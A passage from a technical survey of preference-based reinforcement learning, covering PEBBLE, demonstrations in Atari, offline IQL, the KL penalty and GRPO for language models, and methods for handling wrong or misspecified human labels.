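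In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. A PPO version of Christiano's system did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. The two systems differed in more than the training algorithm, because PEBBLE also let the robot explore without any reward before the first question and chose its questions differently. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *B-Pref*, giving both systems the same initial exploration and the same way of choosing questions. PEBBLE still did better in most settings, by a wide margin when a robot arm had to handle objects.

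PEBBLE also trained Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano's team used 900. Nobody measured the quality of the two backflips on a common scale, so the saving is only roughly known.

This approach is still a standard choice for online robot experiments. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trains its agents with PEBBLE's version of SAC and compares its method with PEBBLE and two other preference-based systems. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) traces a line of work from PEBBLE to newer methods that change how the agent explores, filter out wrong labels or use ties.

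### Demonstrations and preferences in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues addressed a different weakness of Christiano's system. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, and comparing examples of its behavior then gives little information. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player must complete a long series of moves before scoring. They therefore started from recordings of an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each game.

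Their algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), trains a critic to estimate the return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It first learns to imitate the expert by pushing the value of the expert's action above those of the alternatives. The teacher then compares 500 pairs of clips from this first policy, and the reward model learns from these comparisons. Each of the 500 rounds that follow consists of 100,000 steps of play, new labels and further training of the reward model. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and reduced versions had as few as 1,133. Most runs used a scripted teacher. In some runs, the system also generated up to 1,000 extra labels by pairing early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

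Training on both demonstrations and preferences outperformed pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played relatively poorly.

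Human labels worked about as well as scripted ones in most games. They did better in BeamRider but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because people rewarded things that don't earn points. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

The team also compared its agents with DQfD trained on the true reward. For this comparison, the reward models were trained on the full schedule of scripted labels plus the automatic ones.

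| Game | Expert's average score | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

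The learned reward led to higher scores than the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. In four other games, it led to scores between 62 and 79 per cent of those achieved with the true reward, and in Hero, Breakout and Seaquest, the scores were a third or less. Seaquest suffered partly because the team, like Christiano's with Hopper, had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty. The agent could gain enough reward to outweigh that penalty by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

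Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the true reward, which the agent received at every step. The labels covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.7 per cent. But this gap is the performance lost by using preferences, and these results suggest it can be large in complicated games even when the teacher makes no mistakes.

The study also provides a rough comparison of off-policy and on-policy learning. Without demonstrations, the off-policy agent scored higher than Christiano's on-policy agent in Enduro (1,600 against 0) and Breakout (100 against 20), but much lower in BeamRider (3,000 against 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800 against 13,000). Their scores in Pong and Seaquest were close. The numbers of labels differed somewhat (6,800 and 5,500), but that cannot explain why each agent did better in some games. PEBBLE's advantage on robots therefore does not show that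 off-policy learning is better everywhere.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline form, the reward model labels the recordings once and the rewards never change. An ordinary off-policy algorithm selects the action with the highest estimated return. For actions that appear nowhere in the recordings, those estimates are partly guesswork, and the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Online, the robot would try the action and the critic would be updated with the lower return that followed, but offline the policy cannot try anything, so the error remains.

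Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deals with this by adding a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the recordings. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of such actions while it trains. For each state, it estimates a return towards the upper end of what the recorded actions achieve. It then imitates the recordings, giving each action the weight

weight = exp(β × advantage)

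With β = 3, one of the settings in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5.

The formula also shows why good offline results can be misleading. If the reward model gave every step a reward of zero, all advantages would be zero, all weights would be equal, and IQL would copy the recordings, which may be enough to score well if the recordings are good. Xu and colleagues tested IQL on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, using a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. On recordings that included expert behaviour, plain imitation scored 95.9, IQL with a learned reward 105.7, and IQL with the true reward 111.5. On recordings of a policy that was still learning, the scores were 11.6, 71.8 and 83.1. The second dataset is a better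 test of a reward model because plain imitation scores far below IQL with the true reward.

Across the paper's nine datasets, IQL averaged 65 with a learned reward and 81 with the true one. The reward model had learned from a million scripted comparisons, far more than people could provide, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers also trained policies with PPO or SAC in the simulator, using the same reward model and no new labels, and these averaged 58. The paper's proposed method, which allows only actions close to those in the recordings, raised that average to 74. All these figures are for the best policy found at any point in training, and choosing that policy requires the true reward.

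IQL is a common choice in recent offline work. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it with rewards learned from human comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) also trains policies offline to test whether its reward models are useful.

### The KL penalty for language models

A robot usually starts with a random policy, which is not worth preserving. A language model can already write fluently before preference training begins, and a policy that chases the reward model's score can lose that ability. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

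R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give that answer. The penalty is named after the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is the average of ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. If β is 0.05 and an answer has become a thousand times more likely, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35 points.

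Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from always giving the same answer. It also keeps the answers in the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on continuing a story in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used the penalty for the second reason, to limit over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

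The reward model scores whole answers, but PPO treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) therefore subtracts each token's share of the penalty from that token's reward, and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward. The shares add up to the penalty for the whole answer.

The strength of the penalty, β, determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the exact policy that maximises the penalised reward:

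best policy(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another and β is 1, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7. With β at 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A penalty of that strength therefore permits very large changes, although a training run of limited length need not reach them. Z also cancels any constant added to all the scores for one prompt, so the missing zero point does no harm here.

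Researchers choose β largely by trial and error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried several values and used 0.05, or 0.0325 with its largest reward models, which benefited from a weaker penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they set a target distance and adjusted β by up to 2 per cent per update to reach it.

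*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) argues that the penalty can hold back useful exploration, and weights it at each token by how certain the starting model was, rather than applying it evenly. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. However, a program can check the answers to these problems, so moving away from the starting model carries less risk there than with a learned reward.

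*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes PPO with a KL penalty as the standard RLHF pipeline. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers it alongside several newer algorithms, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Lambert describes preference training as one of three stages that follow a language model's initial training, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

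GRPO does without a critic. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, often eight, and computes

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the average score removes any constant that applies to the whole prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, which comparisons also determine poorly. However, the division can turn a tiny difference between scores into as large an advantage as a big difference would produce, even when the tiny difference is only a reward model error. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses GRPO with checkable mathematics and programming tasks and a β of 0.04. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward model and a β of 0.002.

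## Wrong labels: how common they are, what they do and how they are filtered

Most of the experiments described so far used scripted teachers that never make mistakes, unlike people and the AI models that sometimes label clips in their place. The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are and which pairs they affect.

### How often labels are wrong

When a task has a ground-truth reward, researchers can count the labels that contradict it. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10 per cent in their Atari experiments with human contractors. Later counts are much higher. For *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had five students with no knowledge of robotics compare clips of Hopper attempting a backflip. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* examined two sets of human labels, pen-human and pen-cloned, for a simulated robot hand.

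Two other studies used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, as teachers. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Both models are old enough that their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

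| Teacher | Task | Labels counted as wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Atari games | 5–10% | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Five students | Hopper backflip | nearly 40% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Human annotators | Robot hand, pen-cloned | 55% | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |
| Human annotators | Robot hand, pen-human | 60% | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |
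| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Robot arm opening a drawer | 36% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, smallest | Balancing a pole on a cart | 46% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, largest | Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, largest | Robot arm moving a football into a goal | 30% | Li and colleagues |

A label can contradict the ground-truth reward even when the labeller was careful. Cheng's team checked the students' labels against the backflip formula that OpenAI's researchers had written by hand. That formula had produced a less elegant flip than human comparisons did, so some of the 40 per cent may reflect flaws in the formula. The students knew only that the robot should do backflips, and 100 of their labels were enough for Cheng's method to train a robot that did several in a row.

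The rates for the robot hand are even harder to attribute to carelessness. Choosing clips at random would contradict the reward half the time, so inattention alone cannot produce a rate of 60 per cent. The annotators were probably judging by something that the reward does not measure. The paper nevertheless treats the contradictions as noise and concludes that label quality is the main limit on its method's performance in these tasks.

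Chatbot answers have no ground-truth reward, so researchers measure how often judgments agree. In the test mentioned earlier, people who judged the same pair of answers twice made the same choice 68 per cent of the time. If each judgment is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.68 when e is 20 per cent. With only 75 comparisons, the 68 per cent could easily be off by ten points. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because two people who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer, and someone who changes their mind may have had good reasons both times.

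### What random errors do to the labels

The simplest kind of error is equally likely on every pair, whatever the clips show. Researchers call this *uniform noise* and simulate it by reversing a random share of a scripted teacher's labels. If a careful teacher would prefer clip A with probability p, and a share e of the labels is reversed at random, the labels favour A with probability

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

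The table shows the effect on a pair where the true probability is 90 per cent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Labels reversed | Labels that favour the better clip | Apparent reward gap | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 6.3 times |
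| 40% | 58% | 0.3 | 25 times |

If fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better clip still wins most of the comparisons, so enough labels will reveal the right order. At 50 per cent, the labels contain no information.

Wrong labels distort the sizes of the rewards more than their order. With 10 per cent errors, no clip can win more than 90 per cent of the labels, so the reward gap between two clips can't appear larger than 2.2. A true gap of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.4, but a true gap of 6 shrinks to 2.2. If the gap of 6 is the penalty for a fall and the gap of 0.5 is the benefit of a slightly faster stride, the reward model will undervalue staying upright relative to speed, which matters when a faster stride carries some risk of falling.

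If the error rate is known, building the formula into the reward model's predictions can undo this distortion. Christiano's and Ibarz's teams both used 0.9 × P + 0.05, which is the formula with e set to 5 per cent, the bottom of the range that Ibarz's team observed.

The last column of the table is calculated from how far the labels are from an even split. Errors multiply that distance by 1 − 2e, and the number of repeated labels needed to distinguish a small majority from chance grows with the inverse square of the distance, so errors multiply the number needed by 1/(1 − 2e)². This applies to pairs that are nearly tied. For the pair in the table, 10 per cent errors would multiply the number by about 2.6 instead of 1.6, because error-free labels on that pair vary so little.

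### Scripted teachers with human faults

To test algorithms against imperfect teachers, Lee and colleagues built a program for *B-Pref* that handles each pair in a fixed order. It first checks whether to skip the pair, then whether to call it a tie. Otherwise it chooses a clip and finally, with some probability, reverses its choice. Changing one setting at a time gives five faulty teachers:

- The random teacher chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most of its errors fall on close pairs.
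- The mistaken teacher reverses 10 per cent of its labels, whatever the pair.
- The myopic teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps have about two-thirds of the total weight.
- The skipping teacher refuses to judge a pair if neither clip earns much reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the two totals are close.

The last two use a threshold that rises as the robot improves. The threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment of the same length. For example, if the policy earns 600 in a 1,000-step episode, the threshold for a 50-step segment is 3.

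Skipping and declaring ties can help, as the experiments on the four-legged robot showed. Wrong labels often led to poor performance with both PEBBLE and the PPO version of Christiano's system. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 per cent errors in B-Pref reduced PEBBLE's performance by 20 per cent. The effect varies a lot between tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' runs on the two-legged Walker, PEBBLE scored 877 out of a possible 1,000 with an error-free teacher, 763 with a myopic one and 749 with one that made 10 per cent mistakes. On the four-legged Quadruped, it scored about the same with the error-free teacher (620) and the myopic one (623), but only 292 with 10 per cent mistakes.

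Language models may be just as sensitive. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10 per cent increase in reversed labels can lower a model's win rate by 30 per cent. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's answers are preferred.

Additional labels help less than the arithmetic for uniform noise suggests. If errors rise from 10 to 20 per cent, about 1.8 times as many labels should be enough to compensate. But in Cheng's experiments with a robot arm that presses a button, PEBBLE succeeded 93 per cent of the time with 10,000 labels and 10 per cent errors, and 26 per cent of the time with 20,000 labels and 20 per cent errors. One likely reason is that the arithmetic assumes repeated votes on the same question, whereas the reward model normally gets one label per pair and can memorise the wrong ones. Another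 likely reason is that errors feed back into online training, because a poor reward model trains a poor policy, whose clips then give the teacher few useful comparisons to make.

### People and scripts differ in more than mistakes

Ibarz's team tested whether labelling mistakes could explain why human labels sometimes worked less well than scripted ones. They reversed the scripted teacher's labels at various rates and retrained the agents. At the 5 to 10 per cent error rate they had observed in people, the effect was minor in most games but severe in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs are ties, so there are few informative labels to outweigh a wrong one.

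Human labels also did clearly worse in Breakout and Pong, where mistakes at this rate explain little of the gap. The contractors emphasised hitting the ball rather than scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In games that need exploration, the annotator tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

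None of B-Pref's teachers has this kind of fault. Each has only one fault, while a real person may be tired, short-sighted and too generous to the agent at the same time. Showing that a method tolerates reversed labels is therefore only part of testing whether it can handle real people's errors. Cheng's team make a similar point about their own results and call for simulated errors closer to real human ones.

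### How RIME filters and reverses suspect labels

Cheng's method, *RIME*, relies on the common observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, a wrong label therefore usually has a higher loss than a right one. RIME is built on PEBBLE and sorts all the labels collected so far each time it updates the reward model.

1. It computes the cross-entropy loss on each label.
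2. It finds ρ, the highest loss among the labels it trained on last time. If every right label has a loss of at most ρ, then reversing one would give a loss of at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.2, for example, any wrong label should have a loss of at least 1.71.
3. It raises this limit by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, because new behaviour can produce high losses even when the labels are right. The multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the limit in the example falls from 2.61 to 2.01.
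4. It trains on the labels below the limit. At 2.01, these are the labels where the reward model gives the teacher's choice a probability of at least 13 per cent.
5. It reverses any label with a loss above 6.9, where the reward model gives the teacher's choice less than one chance in a thousand, and trains on the reversed version. It leaves out the labels in between, but may accept them in a later round.

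This procedure needs a reasonably good reward model, but the model starts out random. During PEBBLE's initial exploration, the robot earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME uses this period to train the reward model to predict the artificial reward, which Cheng's team calls a *warm start*. The reward model is then no longer random when the first labels arrive, and the robot loses less of what it learned while exploring.

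On Walker, with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, PEBBLE scored 431. The warm start alone raised the score to 483, the filter alone to 457, and the two together to 741. For the button-pressing arm, which had 20 times as many labels, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22 to 65 per cent, and adding the warm start raised it to 80 per cent. A warm start seems to matter most when labels are scarce.

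In five of six comparisons, RIME also did better than PEBBLE with twice as many labels. But on Cheetah, a running robot, the two methods had almost the same average across five error rates (602 and 605). Some tasks also needed a great many labels. The hammering task used 80,000 when 30 per cent were wrong, which would take a person about 90 hours to provide at four seconds each.

When more than about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, adding more labels did not make the method work well. On Walker, ten times as many labels raised the score from 498 to 555 with 40 per cent errors, and from 164 to 313 with 45 per cent. Cheng's team also ran the method with 50 per cent errors, where the labels contain no information, and it still scored 217 with 10,000 labels. A Walker score of around 200 is therefore no evidence that the reward model has learned anything from the teacher.

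The filter is also partly circular, because it uses the reward model to choose the labels that will train the reward model. By the end of training on the button task, the limit had settled at 0.71, which meant that a label passed only if the reward model gave the teacher's choice a probability of at least 49 per cent. The filter therefore rejected almost every label that contradicted the reward model's existing predictions. If those predictions were wrong, it excluded the labels that could have corrected them.

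### Three reward models that select labels for each other

*TREND* tries to avoid this circularity by training three reward models that start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. In each batch, the first model selects the 60 per cent of labels on which its loss is lowest, and the second model trains on them. The second selects labels for the third, and the third selects for the first. If one model has memorised a wrong label, another model that has not memorised it may still have a high loss on that label and exclude it.

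On the hammering task with 40 per cent errors, about 80 per cent of the selected labels were right. Out of every 100 labels, the method therefore kept about 48 right ones and 12 wrong ones, and rejected 12 right ones and 28 wrong ones. If the remaining errors were still uniformly random, those 60 labels would be worth about five times as much as the original 100. They are probably worth less than that, because the wrong labels that were kept are the ones that fit the models' existing predictions. Even so, exchanging labels worked better than letting each model select its own, and both worked better than PEBBLE without a filter.

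TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy first learns to imitate them, and they then make up a quarter to a half of its training data. These demonstrations account for much of the method's success. On the button task with 40 per cent of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely, selection alone reached about 40 per cent success, and selection with one demonstration reached about 90 per cent. PEBBLE and RIME did worse than TREND even with the same demonstrations.

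On the drawer task, where 36 per cent of Gemini's labels were wrong, the method still reached about 90 per cent success, compared with about 20 per cent for an existing method that did not filter them. On the hammer and button tasks, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, both methods performed poorly.

### Losses that tolerate errors

Another approach keeps every label but limits the influence of those that contradict the reward model. The ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, but the mean absolute error, which for a clear preference is 1 − P(teacher's choice), never exceeds 1. Its gradient is also close to zero when the reward model gives the teacher's choice a very low probability, so a wrong label of this kind has little effect on training. However, a correct label has just as little effect if the reward model gives it a very low probability by mistake. A compromise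 called t-CE replaces the logarithm in cross-entropy with the first few terms of a series. With four terms, the loss is at most about 2.08.

Cheng and colleagues added several such techniques to PEBBLE and compared them with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. Adaptive denoising drops the labels with the highest losses, up to a maximum share. The first two columns show scores out of 1,000, and the last two show success rates.

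| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| With t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| With adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing again made little difference. Removing suspect labels generally worked better than changing the loss, although results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for RIME on the hammer task. The maximum share for adaptive denoising was 30 per cent, exactly the true error rate, which gave it an advantage that real users would lack.

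For language models, Xu and colleagues put the flip formula into the loss and estimate a separate error rate for each pair of answers. The estimate uses the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's implied reward scores. A label has no effect on training if its pair has an estimated error rate of 50 per cent, and above that it can count as a preference for the other answer. Two earlier losses, cDPO and rDPO, use the same error rate for every pair.

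The data do not show which labels are errors. Xu's team assume that people's real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that distractions or tampering then reverse some of the labels. If annotators often choose the answer with the lower estimated reward when comparing two long answers, they may have been tired, but they may also have noticed something the reward model does not capture. In the second case, the method could correct a real preference as if it were an error.

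### Errors that follow a pattern

RIME and TREND were developed mainly against uniform noise, but real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs. Li and colleagues tested RIME with *structured noise*, where the chance of an error depends on what the pair looks like. They started from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes and then reversed labels according to several rules:

- *Distance* noise affects pairs whose recorded states and actions are similar.
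- *Encoder* noise is based on similarity too, but measures it after a neural network has compressed each clip into a short list of numbers.
- *Magnitude* noise affects pairs that differ greatly in the size of the torques, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and confuse the viewer.
- *Margin* noise affects the pairs to which the current reward model gives the closest totals, so its targets change during training.
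- *Hybrid* noise combines margin noise with one of the other three.
- *Adversarial* noise reverses the labels whose wrong version best fits the reward model's predictions, in an attempt to get past RIME's filter.

The table gives RIME's average score over five runs, with 30 per cent of the labels reversed.

| Type of error | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
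| Distance | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Encoder | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Encoder hybrid | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

RIME scored lower with all eight structured types than with uniform noise on Cheetah and Quadruped, but with only two of them on Walker. When 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, structured noise gave a lower score than uniform noise in 20 of 24 cases. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which often had a standard deviation of 100 to 200 points. RIME's score of 363 on Walker with uniform noise is also half of what Cheng's team reported in a very similar set-up. The results are therefore good evidence that structured errors are often harder for RIME than uniform ones, but weak evidence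 of how the individual types rank.

The filter can catch a wrong label only where the reward model already makes a clear prediction, and margin noise puts the wrong labels on the other pairs. When the reward model gives two clips the same total, the loss is 0.69 whichever clip the teacher chooses. In Cheng's experiments, RIME's loss limit settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on the button task, so a wrong label on such a pair would have passed.

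Magnitude noise was much less harmful than uniform noise on Walker. Li's team suggest that this is because RIME can easily learn that labels on pairs with very different torques are wrong. But magnitude noise was more harmful than uniform noise on the other two robots at this error rate, so the explanation is incomplete at best. The adversarial errors, designed to defeat the filter, also did less harm on Walker than random ones.

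### Whether filtering is worth it

Li's team also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE; RUNE, which encourages the robot to explore where several reward models disagree; and SURF, which uses its own reward model to label additional pairs. Across the types and rates of structured noise, RIME did not come first in 94 per cent of cases on Cheetah, 63 per cent on Walker and 56 per cent on Quadruped.

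If the four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75 per cent of cases, so these figures are less bad for filtering than they look. Against that baseline, RIME did badly on Cheetah but better than average on the other two robots. RIME also had no advantage over PEBBLE on Cheetah even with uniform noise. The results support the narrower conclusion that a filter can be useless or harmful on some tasks, and that a user without a ground-truth reward would struggle to know which ones.

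RUNE was generally the most stable of the four methods, and SURF was often the worst. A likely reason is that a reward model trained on wrong labels produces more wrong labels, which SURF then adds to the training data.

### Why errors on near-identical pairs do less harm

Suppose one clip shows a pole leaning by two degrees, another shows it leaning by three, and the teacher mistakenly prefers the second. Training raises the predicted reward at three degrees and lowers it at two. Because the states are so similar, the network gives them almost the same reward, and the two changes mostly cancel. Even if some of the error remains, a policy trained to favor three degrees over two will still keep the pole up. Preferring a fallen pole to an upright one would do far more damage, but a teacher is much less likely to make that mistake.

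The smallest Qwen model made mostly the first kind of mistake on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Although 46 per cent of its labels were wrong, the agent still learned to balance the pole, with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better). When the same share of errors was spread evenly over all pairs, the return was −2,237.

So many errors can still leave enough information if they fall on pairs that are hard to tell apart. If the model guessed whenever it could not tell two images apart and was right otherwise, a 46 per cent error rate would mean that it guessed on about 92 per cent of the pairs. The other 8 per cent of the labels would all be correct, and they would cover the pairs that differ most. With uniform noise at the same rate, every kind of pair has 46 per cent errors, and the whole set is only as informative as an error-free set less than 1 per cent of its size.

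The advantage did not hold at lower error rates. The middle-sized Qwen model had an error rate of 7 per cent, and its agent reached −158, while the agent trained with uniform noise at the same rate reached −22. The larger models had only one run each, so this could be chance. On the football task, no agent succeeded with either kind of error.

However, clips that look similar can differ in value. In the football task, the goal sometimes almost hides the ball, so two images can look alike even though the ball is in a much better position in one. On Cheetah with 40 per cent errors, RIME scored 270 when the errors fell on pairs with similar states and actions, but only 2 when they fell on pairs with similar predicted rewards. Two clips with the same predicted reward can show completely different behaviour, and the label may be the only evidence of which behaviour is better.

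Errors that follow a pattern can do damage even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose that 10 per cent of all labels are wrong, and that all the errors fall on the 12 per cent of pairs in which the ball is partly hidden. More than 80 per cent of the labels on those pairs are then wrong. The reward model can learn the right order if fewer than 50 per cent of labels are wrong, but this limit applies to each kind of pair separately. It will therefore learn the wrong order for partly hidden balls, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more confident. A filter may then reject the few right labels because they contradict the reward model.

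Xie and colleagues' method tolerates wrong labels without identifying them. It keeps a large set of possible reward functions and uses each batch of labels to eliminate some of them. If it eliminated every function that contradicted any label, a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the correct function. They therefore assume a maximum number of errors per batch and eliminate only the functions that contradict more labels than that. With a batch of ten and a maximum of two errors, a function is eliminated only if it contradicts at least three labels.

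In robot experiments, this method performed about as well as existing methods or better when the labels had no errors, and significantly better when many were wrong. The guarantee does not depend on which labels are wrong, so it also covers errors that follow a pattern. But someone has to choose the maximum in advance. If it is too low, one bad batch can still eliminate the correct reward function, and if it is too high, each batch eliminates fewer incorrect ones.

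## When people's choices do not follow the assumed rule

A teacher who never makes a mistake can still mislead the reward model by choosing differently from how training assumes. Statisticians call this mismatch *misspecification*. Real people depart from each part of the usual rule. Under that rule, teachers add up the reward in each clip, giving every moment the same weight, and tend to pick the clip with the larger total. The rule also assumes that all teachers have the same reward in mind and can see everything that earns it.

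Collecting more labels averages out random errors but does not correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. Suppose two clips earn the same reward, but people prefer clip A 60 per cent of the time because it ends in a promising position. With 100 labels, the measured share would usually fall between 50 and 70 per cent, so a tie would remain plausible. With 10,000 labels, it would usually fall between 59 and 61 per cent, and the reward model would put A's total reward 0.4 above B's with little uncertainty. More labels of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty further without correcting the error. Filtering out wrong labels would not help either, because the labels are consistent with one another.

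### Judging the decisions and not the outcome

Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip by how good its decisions were as well as by the reward collected in it. In their example maze, every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the exit. Suppose two clips, each two steps long, both start five steps from the exit.

| | Clip A: towards the exit | Clip B: away from it |
|---|---|---|
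| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible return from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

*Regret* is the amount of return that the agent's decisions threw away. If chance plays no part, it is

regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from the end)

The summed-reward rule predicts that people will choose each of these clips half the time. Knox and colleagues' rule uses the same logistic formula but replaces summed reward with regret, where lower is better. It predicts that people will choose clip A 98 per cent of the time.

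The two rules can also produce opposite preferences. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second has lost any reward so far, so the summed-reward rule favours the first.

When outcomes depend on chance, the regret rule compares the average result of each action with that of the best action. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 one time in a thousand. Buying it loses 0.90 on average compared with not buying, so a clip of a winning purchase has a regret of 0.90, even though its summed reward is 99.

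Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in their delivery task better than summed reward did, and that it led to policies closer to what people wanted. They also proved that if a teacher follows the regret rule, even with perfect consistency, unlimited labels covering every pair of segments are enough to determine which policies are best. The summed-reward rule lacks this guarantee. In the earlier choice between a safe option worth 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, a teacher who judges by regret prefers a clip of the gamble even when it loses, because taking it was the right decision. If the win were worth only 9, the same teacher would prefer the safe clip. A consistent teacher who judges by outcomes would give the same labels in both cases.

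The human evidence comes from one small grid world, where a computer can work out the best policy and a person can usually recognise a good move. Both tasks are harder with a robot. To use the regret rule, the algorithm must estimate the best possible return under the current reward model and re-estimate it each time that model changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with.

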